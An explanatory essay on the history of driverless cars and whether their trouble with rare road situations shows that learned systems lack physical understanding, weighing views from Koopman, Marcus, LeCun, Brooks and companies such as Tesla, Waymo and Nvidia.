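# Rare situations in automated driving as a test of how learned systems cope with the physical world

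## How driverless cars came about and why rare situations matter

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving. In the second half of the 1980s, research groups in Germany and the United States had vans that could follow roads on their own. More than thirty years passed before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. In late 2026, the largest American operator, Google's sister company Waymo, serves fifteen cities. Engineers have spent much of the time in between on situations that are each rare but common as a group, such as a flooded street or a worker directing traffic by hand.

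Rare driving situations also matter outside transport. Driving is a physical task that software trained on examples now performs in public every day, and the training helps least in rare situations. They therefore test what researchers call embodied generalization, the ability to act competently with a physical body in situations unlike those met in training.

### What a driving system does

Driving software repeats the same cycle many times a second. It turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and what is on it. It predicts where other road users will go in the next few seconds, plans a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. If a cyclist is riding toward a parked van, for example, the software has to find her in the sensor data, allow for the chance that she will swing out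 around the van, choose a speed that leaves her room, and brake accordingly. According to the Computer History Museum, sensing and reacting were already feasible with known technology when enthusiasts first dreamed of such cars in the 1960s. The unknown part was interpretation, where a program may confuse a pedestrian with her reflection in a puddle.

A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. Each part passes the next a description in a format that people designed, such as a list of vehicles, pedestrians and lanes with their positions and speeds. After a mistake, engineers can inspect that list to see which part went wrong, but the planner receives no information about anything the list has no entry for. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path. Engineers do not have to decide beforehand which features of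 a scene matter, but they cannot easily find the step at which a bad decision arose. Many systems fall between the two, with learned networks inside each module.

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the industry's scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, and nobody in the car has to take over. At Level 5 the system would drive wherever a person could, but no company offers this.

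The operational design domain is the set of places, road types, weather and hours in which the system is designed to operate. Waymo's domain differs from city to city. Until November 2026, its passengers could take freeway trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, while its cars in Las Vegas, Dallas and Denver kept to city streets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Then California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. An operator can thus exclude a troublesome kind of road, and any success rate for a Level 4 system applies only within limits that the operator and its regulators chose.

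### From test vans to robotaxis

Early planners hoped to automate the roads rather than the cars. General Motors showed automated highways at the 1939 World's Fair, and Congress approved $650 million for an automated highway system as late as 1991, according to InsideEVs. The approach that lasted came from Ernst Dickmanns in Munich, who put cameras and computers into a five-ton van named VaMoRs. Dyna-Vision's *First‘s in real-time vision with the test vehicle VaMoRs* dates the first fully autonomous runs to 1986, on a Daimler-Benz skidpan at up to 36 km/h. In 1987 the van reached its top speed of 96 km/h on an Autobahn that a paper from his group in the *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)* describes as empty. It was certified for public traffic in 1992, on condition that at least three people were aboard. By 1995 a Mercedes S-Class from the European Prometheus project could drive the 1,758 km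 from Munich to Copenhagen and back, overtaking other cars. Its longest stretch without human intervention was 158 km, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

Dickmanns's software tracked features that a programmer had picked, such as the lines painted on the road. At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau instead trained a small neural network, ALVINN, to turn a camera image directly into a steering direction, making it an early end-to-end model. *ALVINN* describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads and then steered a van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. At a fork, its output could favor both branches at once, and the steering oscillated between them.

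Pomerleau next trained the network to reproduce the recorded driving of a person at the wheel, an approach called imitation learning. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he reported that after training on about five minutes of a person's driving on a given kind of road, the network could steer the van along new stretches of that kind at up to 20 miles per hour. He also explained that plain copying fails because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of a car recovering after drifting toward the edge. Once the network makes a small error, it is in a situation that its training didn't cover. Long straight stretches were also a problem, because training on them overwrote what the network had learned about curves.

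His remedy was to shift each camera image sideways in software, seven steps to the left and seven to the right, and compute the steering correction for each shifted view. This worked because the correct steering for a displaced car can be calculated from geometry, which is not true of the correct response to a flooded road. Even within road-following, a version trained on simulated roads with gentle bends steered badly when the test road curved sharply. ALVINN's runs covered half a mile at most, ending at the end of the road or at an intersection too difficult for it.

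A different Carnegie Mellon program, RALPH, steered a minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego in July 1995, a trip the university promoted as "No Hands Across America". A member of the team, writing in The Robot Report, puts the autonomous share at 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. That figure covers only steering. According to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, the two researchers worked the throttle and brake throughout. They also had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, and when low sun or shadows interfered with the camera, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). These are ordinary conditions, but the program could not handle them.

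The next push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which offered prizes for driverless races. On March 13, 2004, fifteen vehicles set off on a 142-mile desert course in California, and the best covered 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). In the autumn of 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course in Nevada, with Stanford University's "Stanley" first in 6 hours and 53 minutes. There was no traffic in the desert, and Chris Urmson, who raced for Carnegie Mellon before he joined Google, recalls in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* that even when Stanley overtook a Carnegie Mellon vehicle on its way to winning, the Carnegie Mellon vehicle was paused.

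The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. According to DARPA, teams had to merge, pass, park and negotiate intersections among driverless and human-driven vehicles on a former air base at Victorville, California. Six of eleven finalists finished. Urmson credits two advances: a spinning lidar with 64 lasers, which took more than a million distance measurements a second, and a detailed digital map, which let a vehicle anticipate where others were likely to go and direct its limited computing power there. Google used both in the program it began in 2009 with Urmson and other veterans of the races. By 2014, its cars had driven more than 700,000 miles autonomously on public roads.

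Google's parent company turned the project into a separate firm, Waymo, in 2016, and in October 2020 Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the general public in suburbs of Phoenix. Its chief American rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled toward the curb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business at the end of 2024.

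In September 2026, Waymo opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Two months later it operated in 15, and its cars still worked in areas mapped beforehand (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). California state data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Earlier in the year, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week across all its markets, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch). Tesla, Zoox and Motional run or are building competing services.

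The people closest to the work expected much of this sooner. Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that, at the time of the 1995 trip, his team had put fully autonomous driving 10 to 20 years off, or 2015 at the latest. He then guessed it would take another five or ten years, and Waymo's small Phoenix service did open within that span. Urmson wrote in 2014 that self-driving vehicles would become "commonplace" in the coming years. Driver assistance became commonplace, but twelve years later cars that need no driver were still a taxi service in selected cities. Congress had called for a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, a target that the National Research Council already considered out of reach in 2002. In 2014, the progress DARPA could list was a driverless truck that Oshkosh Defense had developed for the Marines, and further development work elsewhere.

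The 1995 trip suggests one reason why such guesses tend to be too early. A car that steers itself for 98 percent of a journey looks almost finished, but it still needs a driver aboard the whole way, and the 98 percent is little help in estimating how many different problems make up the rest.

### Edge cases and the long tail

Engineers call those problems edge cases, which confuses people because the term suggests something unusual. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for some thirty years, more usefully defines an edge case as a situation missing from or under-represented in a system's training data, whether or not a person would find it odd. Construction workers' bright vests are common, but they are an edge case for a system whose training drives avoided construction zones. His team once tested a perception system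 that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked such examples.

The related term in machine learning is out-of-distribution, which describes a situation that differs statistically from a model's training data. Koopman pictures the training data as clusters of points, one for dry roads and one for wet. A new situation may fall between the clusters, like a damp road with no puddles, which the model may arbitrarily treat as either dry or wet. It may also lie far outside every cluster, like a frozen road, where the model has no basis for extrapolating from the data.

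Other edge cases are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the pole is loose and a road worker is holding it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around to "slow". Any decent training set contains stop signs, poles and pedestrians, but the correct behavior here depends on the relation between them. The Cruise crash was similar. Pulling over after a collision is normally sound practice, but it became dangerous because a person lay under the car.

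A complete catalogue of situations is also impossible because ordinary elements can combine in so many ways. A list of 100 elements yields 161,700 sets of three, even before counting the ways each set could be arranged. Most sets will need no special handling, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Some situations occur in the same world the training data were drawn from but are so rare that the data don't include them. Koopman compares them to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would have roughly one chance in 290 of finding a grand prize, and might conclude that no such prize exists. Severe crashes are likewise very rare per mile, but they matter more than anything else in the data.

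A distribution has a long tail, or heavy tail, when many kinds of event are each rare but together make up a share too large to ignore. Suppose ten kinds of problem each arise once in 100,000 miles. A car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and ten repairs eliminate them all. Now suppose a thousand kinds each arise once in 10 million miles. The car still meets a problem every 10,000 miles on average, but ten repairs remove only one percent of them. The failure rate is the same in both cases at the start and differs only as repairs accumulate.

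### What would count as evidence

There is more than one possible explanation for the decades between the first vans and the present taxi service. Learned software may cope badly with new situations. Or it may cope fairly well, but companies and regulators require a failure rate so low that reaching and demonstrating it takes years.

Koopman also says that, absent an equipment defect, any mistake by the car shows by definition that it met an edge case. That is a sensible rule for engineers, who ought to treat every mistake as a gap in training, but it is no use for studying generalization, because the claim that a system fails on edge cases could then never turn out false. To learn whether a system generalizes, an observer has to establish from the training data that a situation was new, independently of how the car behaved. Companies rarely publish what that data contained, and it gets harder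 to guess as mileage grows. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). A fleet that has driven that far has already recorded many scenes that a private motorist would call extraordinary. If a car passes smoothly through a street parade, the software may have generalized, or the parade may have resembled earlier ones the fleet had recorded.

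The outcome must also have come from the learned software itself. A car may get past a blocked street because the map marked the closure, because an engineer wrote a rule for that case, or because a remote employee looked at the camera images and suggested a way around. These are all reasonable ways to run a taxi service, but they do not show what the trained model could have done alone. Likewise, a crash reveals little about generalization if no driver could have avoided it or if a sensor never registered the hazard.

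An observer can learn more from how cars perform after a company retrains them on one kind of mistake than from a single success or failure. The cars may improve only in that situation or also in related situations that the new data left out. If training on flooded underpasses also keeps the cars out of flooded parking lots, they have learned something about water.

The kind of knowledge a situation requires also matters. Understanding a stop sign in a worker's hand takes knowledge of a social convention, namely what road crews do. Koopman describes another encounter that required physical knowledge. He saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed off. The dog was standing on only its hind legs, and he worked out that it was straining against a cable leash, too thin for him to see, stretched across the gap he might otherwise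 have driven through. If a car slowed for that dog with no such leash in its training data and no help from a remote employee, that would be evidence of embodied generalization.

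## The view that rare situations expose a lack of physical understanding

When Koopman worked out that the dog in the road was on a leash, he used knowledge that he did not get from driving. Several well-known researchers think that today's learning methods do not produce knowledge of this kind, and that this is why driverless cars have taken so long. Put together, the remarks of four of them make the following argument:

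1. Learned systems interpolate between examples. They do well on cases close to their training data and badly on distant ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, recalls that when he pushed small neural networks to generalize in the 1990s, "things got systematically bad far from the training space".
2. The road keeps producing cases that no example covers. "No matter how much data these things are trained on, there's always something new," wrote Marcus, in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, in August 2023.
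3. People get through such cases with a general grasp of objects, forces and other people's intentions. Drivers who meet something entirely new "find a way to muddle through", as Koopman puts it, partly because their picture of how the world works reaches beyond what they have seen.
4. Therefore the slow progress of driverless cars shows that learned systems lack this general grasp. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in April 2026 that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

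Marcus and LeCun explicitly conclude that rare situations expose a lack of physical understanding. Koopman agrees with them about the software but thinks a safe taxi service is possible anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more concerned with the gap between a working demonstration and a working business.

### Similarity and rules

Marcus's argument began with English verbs. A learner can pick up irregular past tenses, such as "sang" and "thought", by their resemblance to other verbs. Regular past tenses follow a rule, add "-ed", which works for any verb. In the 1990s Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the mind uses both methods, against researchers who wanted a single network to learn every verb by similarity. Pinker's example was a sentence in which Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev. People can easily form the verb's past tense, even though it is new and may sound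 like no other verb.

Marcus applies the same reasoning to a crash involving an overturned double trailer. He quotes Koopman's explanation that the system had not been trained on pictures of such a thing and so could not identify it, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road. Marcus argues that the car needed an abstract rule, "don't run into big things", that holds whichever way up the truck is. He thinks neural networks have no good way to learn such general rules, because training shapes them around particular examples. He proposes combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules.

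General knowledge also affects what people see. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus imagines ripples in a stream that happen to look like a car. He would dismiss the resemblance because he knows that cars don't float, but a system that relies on resemblance alone could not rule out a car on those grounds.

Some of his examples are out of date. In 2016 he listed snow and rain among the conditions the cars had difficulty with, but by 2023 he conceded that they had become less of a problem. Both essays predate Waymo's expansion of 2025 and 2026. His remaining claim, that new cases never stop coming, has support from inside the industry. In Tech Brew (2026), Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, gives the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. As Waymo expands, its cars keep encountering situations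 for which they have no prepared response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

A growing number of incidents is weak evidence for this view, though, because the fleet is growing too. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that the fleet has quintupled. Five times as many cars will meet about five times as many unusual situations, so incidents can increase even if each car copes better than it used to. Some of the situations that cause trouble are also not rare. On July 4, 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks, and in a letter that month a federal regulator wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". If the regulator is right, some failures that companies attribute to rare situations are failures to handle ordinary ones, and more data might well fix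 them.

### Predicting what an action will do

LeCun thinks the defect is instead that neural networks lack a world model. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he defines this as a model that takes the state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. He does not object to neural networks in general. He won the Turing Award for work on the kind that now underlies much of computer vision, and he counts the automatic emergency brakes built on it as a success that saves lives.

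A machine with such a model can plan. In the procedure LeCun (2026) describes in *World Models*, the system forms a representation of the present situation, proposes a sequence of actions, predicts where they would lead, and scores that outcome against its goal and safety limits. It then searches for the sequence with the best score. If a car comes up behind a fallen tree, an end-to-end model needs training examples that resemble the scene. A planner that had never encountered a fallen tree could still compare squeezing past, reversing and waiting, provided that its model predicted each outcome correctly. LeCun says people plan like this all the time in situations they have never faced.

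LeCun argues that training a network to predict video frame by frame will not produce a world model. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, an investor whose firm backs his company, he gives the example of a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when released, but nobody can predict the exact direction, and a network that must get every pixel right wastes capacity on the unpredictable part. His own designs make their predictions in an abstract representation that leaves such details out. When researchers showed one of them, V-JEPA, a video in which a thrown ball vanishes in mid-air, its prediction error rose sharply. Psychologists use the same kind of test on infants. A ten-month-old is surprised to see a toy car float, while a six-month-old barely pays attention. LeCun takes the V-JEPA result as a sign that the network has acquired some common sense. The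 evidence is modest, because detecting that a ball has disappeared is very different from deciding how to drive around a hazard, and the planning he reported involved simple tasks, mostly in simulation. He also has a financial stake in this approach, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

Most of LeCun's criticism is about language models and only partly applies to robotaxis. A chatbot produces words without predicting their effects, but a modular driving system predicts other road users' movements and plans around them, so it has a narrow world model of sorts. The open question for driving is whether those predictions are accurate in scenes unlike the training data, and LeCun's criticism of chatbots does not answer it.

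His more specific claim about driving is that companies cannot get a machine to match people's reliability just by imitating them, even with millions of hours of recorded driving, while a teenager learns in a few hours of practice. He adds that the robotaxis that do work are "very heavily engineered". Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, likewise says that deploying such cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Thirumalai has a commercial reason to say so, since a shortcut would help Waymo's newer rivals most.

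### Demonstrations, deployment and human help

Brooks, who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, has publicly scored his own forecasts every year since 2018. He often complains that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviews twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. He judged that none of the eighteen that had come due had come true.

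In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in the summer of 2026, Brooks says that Waymo only "appears" to have delivered self-driving cars, because staff answer customers' calls, instruct the cars remotely, and go out to shut doors that passengers left open. He sees the same gap between appearance and ability in household robots. Their makers film them in uncluttered sets with wide walkways and nobody else around, and he has yet to see even a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around an ordinary, messy home.

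Brooks's best evidence for a lack of understanding comes from his own street, a steep hill in San Francisco. In November 2025 a FedEx truck was parked there facing uphill while its driver unloaded a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked at it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. He writes that any human driver would have realized that the truck would not back down the hill, and would have turned around. The car eventually turned around, and he infers that a remote employee had told it to. This is one man's account of one encounter, but it illustrates the argument well, because the objects were ordinary, their arrangement was odd, and the car repeatedly tried a maneuver that a little reasoning would have ruled out.

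The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, looked worse but is much weaker evidence, because the problem was a backlog of confirmation requests rather than the cars' grasp of traffic lights. Waymo cars stood still at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections. Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. It said some cars had also asked staff for confirmation, under a precaution left over from early deployment, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer. Brooks himself describes the precaution as a debugging feature that had stayed in the code.

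Koopman, who is as pessimistic about the software as anyone cited here, wrote in 2026 that machine learning "has no common sense, and is uneven at best at faking common sense." He expects the heavy tail to stay unsolved for the foreseeable future, partly because a changing world keeps producing new rare events. He thinks that even catching enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

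Koopman also distinguishes two abilities that are both called "understanding": extrapolating correctly to a new case, and noticing that something feels wrong and slowing down to buy time, as he did when he saw the dog. He says machine learning tends to be overconfident in just those situations. His remedy is for the car to recognize when it needs help and for a remote person to supply the common sense, a combination he says can be safe under the right conditions. This does not depend on a breakthrough in machine learning, which he does not expect.

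Brooks, too, gives Waymo "a shot at succeeding" with its current mix of software and staff. LeCun and Marcus would not count such success as physical understanding, and they disagree about how to achieve that understanding. LeCun expects networks to learn the missing knowledge from video and other sensory data once their designers change what the networks predict. Marcus doubts that networks trained on examples will ever learn sufficiently abstract rules.

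### What would change their minds

LeCun has given the clearest test of intelligence. In Zurich in June 2026, he said he would count a system as intelligent if it could learn to drive in about 20 hours, or do new tasks with little or no training. A perfect driverless car would not pass on its driving alone. He said engineers can probably build a machine for any single task, self-driving included, if they spend enough on it. *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, in The Next Web, reports that a month later he again cited the absence of Level 5 cars as proof of what AI lacks. The two statements are compatible if general intelligence would lead to Level 5 cars but other methods could too. But then robotaxi progress could never count against his view, so anyone who wants to prove him wrong has to look at how fast systems learn.

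In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at arbitrary places in a major American city before 2032. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one eight years early, but he declined to count it because people still intervene. More recently he relaxed his definition to include cars with remote helpers for another forecast, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He watches how often people have to intervene because he expects that rate to decide whether the business makes money. The rate would also help test the argument that the cars lack physical understanding, if companies published it along with the reasons for each intervention.

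Koopman does not propose a test of common sense, but he holds that robotaxis need remote assistants outside tightly limited conditions, so a general service that ran safely without them would be evidence against his view. Marcus says that AI has no "general solution to the outlier problem", but he does not say what evidence would show that someone had found one. His concession about snow and rain suggests that mastering individual conditions would not be enough.

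### From failures to a lack of understanding

Human drivers also fail, in both rare and common situations. Traffic crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024 (Defant, 2026, *Driverless Cars and Human Error*). If failing in some rare situations showed that a driver has no general understanding, people would have none either.

Defenders of this view can reply that many human failures come from drinking, falling asleep or using a phone, in drivers who know what they should be doing. Software doesn't have these lapses, so when its sensors have registered a hazard and it still responds badly, the mistake is more likely to reflect something it never learned. This reply is fair, but it doesn't cover every human error. Sober, attentive people also drive into floodwater because they misjudge its depth, and a single bad judgment like this is compatible with a good deal of general knowledge.

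A pattern of failures would be stronger evidence, especially if a person with ordinary knowledge would make none of them. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* lists several candidates from the past year or so: recalls after a Zoox car failed to recognize smoke, after Waymo cars drove into flooded streets, and after others entered closed roads. But such lists leave out the new scenes that the cars handled well. Suppose one fleet meets 10,000 new scenes in a month and mishandles 20, while another meets 40 and also mishandles 20. The news reports would look the same, although the first fleet handles nearly all of its new scenes and the second only half.

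The premise that networks interpolate also doesn't settle whether they can handle rare situations. Every useful network handles some inputs it has never seen, as ALVINN did when it steered along new stretches of road, so the dispute is about how far from its examples a system can go. How far a new scene is from those examples depends on how the system represents it. A trailer on its side looks unlike any upright truck in a camera image, but it would resemble thousands of training examples in a representation that records only the size and position of solid objects. A network that had learned such a representation could deal with the trailer by interpolating. Marcus would answer that networks don't reliably learn such representations. He may be right, but showing this requires evidence about particular networks, beyond the fact that they interpolate.

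LeCun gives a reason not to treat understanding as all or nothing. He says human intelligence is not general either, because evolution specialized it for what people needed to survive, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. On that view, a person and a driving system both have limited competence, but the person's happens to cover most situations on a street. The failures described here are reasonable evidence that the software's competence is narrower, but not that it has none. LeCun's comparison of training hours is harder to answer, because even if the cars stopped making mistakes, he could still ask why they had needed so much more practice than a teenager.

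## The view that larger learned driving models will generalize

A teenager who learns to drive in a few hours has already spent about sixteen years finding out how objects move and what people are likely to do. One reply to LeCun is to give a driving network similar background knowledge by training it on a great deal of data about the world before teaching it to drive. Tesla, Waymo, the chip maker Nvidia and the London company Wayve all now do some version of this. Their engineers expect a large enough model, trained on broad enough data, to learn patterns that also hold in situations it never saw, though they disagree about what else a car needs.

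### Why rare situations may have a common structure

If rare driving problems have something in common, a fleet does not need a separate fix for each one. A mattress, a ladder and a dead deer on a freeway all require much the same response. The car must notice that something solid is in its lane, judge whether it can stop in time, and check whether the next lane is free. A model that has learned to do this for a few dozen objects might well do it for hundreds more.

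The same reasoning applies to unusual combinations. The 100 elements that form 161,700 sets of three form only 4,950 pairs. A model could learn what each pair, such as a child and a rolling ball, means for a driver. If the right behavior in a larger scene follows from its pairs, the model then has far less to learn than the number of scenes suggests. The argument fails where a third element changes the meaning of the other two, as the loose pole does in Koopman's stop-sign example.

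People who hold this view blame the failures of the 2010s on the software of the time. When Wayve started in 2017, most driving software consisted of huge hand-written programs meant to cover every edge case, such as steering around a double-parked car, according to Sequoia Capital's interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Engineers also decided in advance what the perception module could report. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, doubts that anyone can "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver".

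Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, gives the example of chickens that want to cross the road and geese that are only loitering beside it, according to Futu. In a modular system, a list of birds and their positions could look the same for both flocks. Learned systems of earlier decades did not have this problem, but they were tiny. One of them, ALVINN, lost its ability to handle curves after too much practice on straight roads, whereas a larger network has the capacity, at least in principle, to retain both skills.

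This defense explains only some of the failures. Waymo's cars already ran on a large learned model when they recently had trouble with flooded streets and closed roads. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) acknowledges that end-to-end driving "remains brittle in safety-critical long-tail scenarios" despite bigger models and more data.

### From general video to a driving path

A model could learn to avoid an overturned trailer even if its driving data contain none. In a first stage called pretraining, the developer trains a network on a huge and varied collection of images, video or text, much of it unrelated to driving. Recordings from cars contain hardly any overturned trailers, but the internet has plenty of video of large objects lying on their sides.

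Companies use different material for this stage. Tesla trained the vision network in version 15 of its driving software on millions of internet videos, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Waymo uses Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Nvidia starts from Cosmos-Reason, a model that takes in both images and text. Nvidia had already trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images, hoping to give it "physical common sense".

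Pretraining is supposed to give the network shared representations. The network turns each object or patch of a scene into a vector (a list of numbers), and things that look or behave alike get similar vectors. If the pretraining was broad enough, an overturned trailer gets a vector close to those of other big, solid obstacles.

The developer then fine-tunes the network by imitation learning on recorded driving. When the model's path differs from the human driver's, the training software adjusts every part of the network that contributed to the difference. Elluswamy wrote in a post reported by Teslarati that corrections "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The network keeps information that helps it choose a path and tends to lose the rest. From many recordings of people braking for ordinary trucks, walls and parked cars, it learns to brake for the kind of vector these obstacles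 produce, so it should brake for the trailer too.

Nvidia has built a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a reason for its decision, and then uses that reason to generate a path for about the next six seconds. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds in the car. To train the model, Nvidia's researchers built a set of driving clips in which a short text ties each decision to something visible in the scene, because they found that existing explanations often contained vague advice to be cautious or reasons like "sunny weather". A last stage of training, called reinforcement learning, rewards good reasons and paths that agree with them. Nvidia reports that the model plans better in difficult cases than a version without the explanations. It also reports steady gains as it enlarged the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training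 adjusts.

The weak point in this view is the link between a model's general knowledge and its steering. A model might describe an overturned trailer correctly and still plan a path into it. Nvidia's reward for agreement between the model's words and its planned path addresses this risk, but the need for it shows that pretraining alone does not ensure agreement.

### Tesla's bet on one large network

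Tesla relies on cameras alone, driving data from millions of customers' cars, and one end-to-end network. It sells cars, a driver-assistance package called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and rides in its own robotaxis, and it plans to sell a humanoid robot called Optimus. The driver-assistance package is a Level 2 system and had nearly 1.5 million paying customers by mid-2026, according to the transcript of an investor call (Tesla, 2026).

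Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD on November 21, 2026. The model that outputs driving actions has about 3 billion parameters, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15’s ‘Reality View’ has one complaint* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says it is roughly ten times the size of its predecessor, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla has published no parameter counts to support that ratio. Tesla also uses the new vision network in its robotaxis and Optimus robots, betting that learning to see for one kind of machine helps with another.

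Elluswamy told investors in July that Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents", and called this "a huge validation of Tesla's entire AI approach". The mileage is too small to support that claim. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one major collision per 660,164 miles, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). At that rate, an average driver would have a better than even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The robotaxis also had easier driving conditions than the average driver. They mostly drove slowly and away from freeways, often in a small part of each city, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026).

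Tesla's executives do not claim their models are reliable enough yet. On the July call, Musk said the main constraint on the robotaxis was "the march of nines", the progress from 99.9 percent reliability to 99.99 percent and beyond, with each added nine cutting failures tenfold. In October, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), Elluswamy still described the main obstacles to expansion as technological, although he thought they might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

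Musk's account of the problem changed. In an earlier statement quoted by Gizmodo, he saw "no fundamental challenges remaining" for Level 5, only many small problems and a long tail of further ones. On July 3, 2021, he wrote on Twitter that generalized self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he had not expected it to be so hard, according to Information Age (2021). Real-world AI is narrower than general AI because it concerns acting in the physical world and leaves out most desk work. Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* reports that he explained the link between driving and AI by saying that people designed the road system for eyes and brains.

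The two statements imply different kinds of work. Engineers can fix many small problems one at a time, but the 2021 statement implies that they need a model with broad physical competence, which should also be useful for robots. LeCun would dispute this argument, because he thinks engineers can solve driving, or any single task, without general intelligence. Musk also has a financial interest in this argument, since he expects the Optimus robot to be Tesla's biggest product.

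Musk's forecasts have been a poor guide to how fast larger models improve. In July 2025, he told investors that owners in some areas would be able to use their cars unsupervised by the end of that year. According to Clubic, Tesla now aims for the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join its robotaxi fleet and stay within its service areas. Tesla has also told owners of cars with an older on-board computer that those cars cannot run the unsupervised version. Musk says the present computer is "enough to solve superhuman driving", but any approach that relies on scale is limited by the size of model a car can run.

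### Wayve, Nvidia and Waymo

Wayve sells driving software to carmakers, including Nissan, so its software must work in vehicles it did not design. Since 2017, Kendall has planned to train one network for the whole driving task, which the company argues can adapt more easily to new cities and conditions. In 2024, Wayve raised $1 billion to build what it called "foundation models for autonomy", meaning large models trained broadly and then adapted to particular uses.

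Nvidia sells computing hardware to companies that build such models and has no taxi fleet of its own. Its researchers planned to release the Alpamayo-R1 models and part of the training data, which would make it easier for others to build on Nvidia's work. Their approach also differs from Tesla's. They say that driving models fail in rare cases partly because their "causal understanding is limited", which is close to LeCun's view, but they expect to fix this by adding explicit reasoning to a pretrained model.

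Waymo tested the single-network idea in EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that turns camera images directly into a driving path. Understanding AI reports that EMMA handled complicated scenes much better than a traditional modular system, but was poor at estimating positions and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov says that such a design "makes it very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

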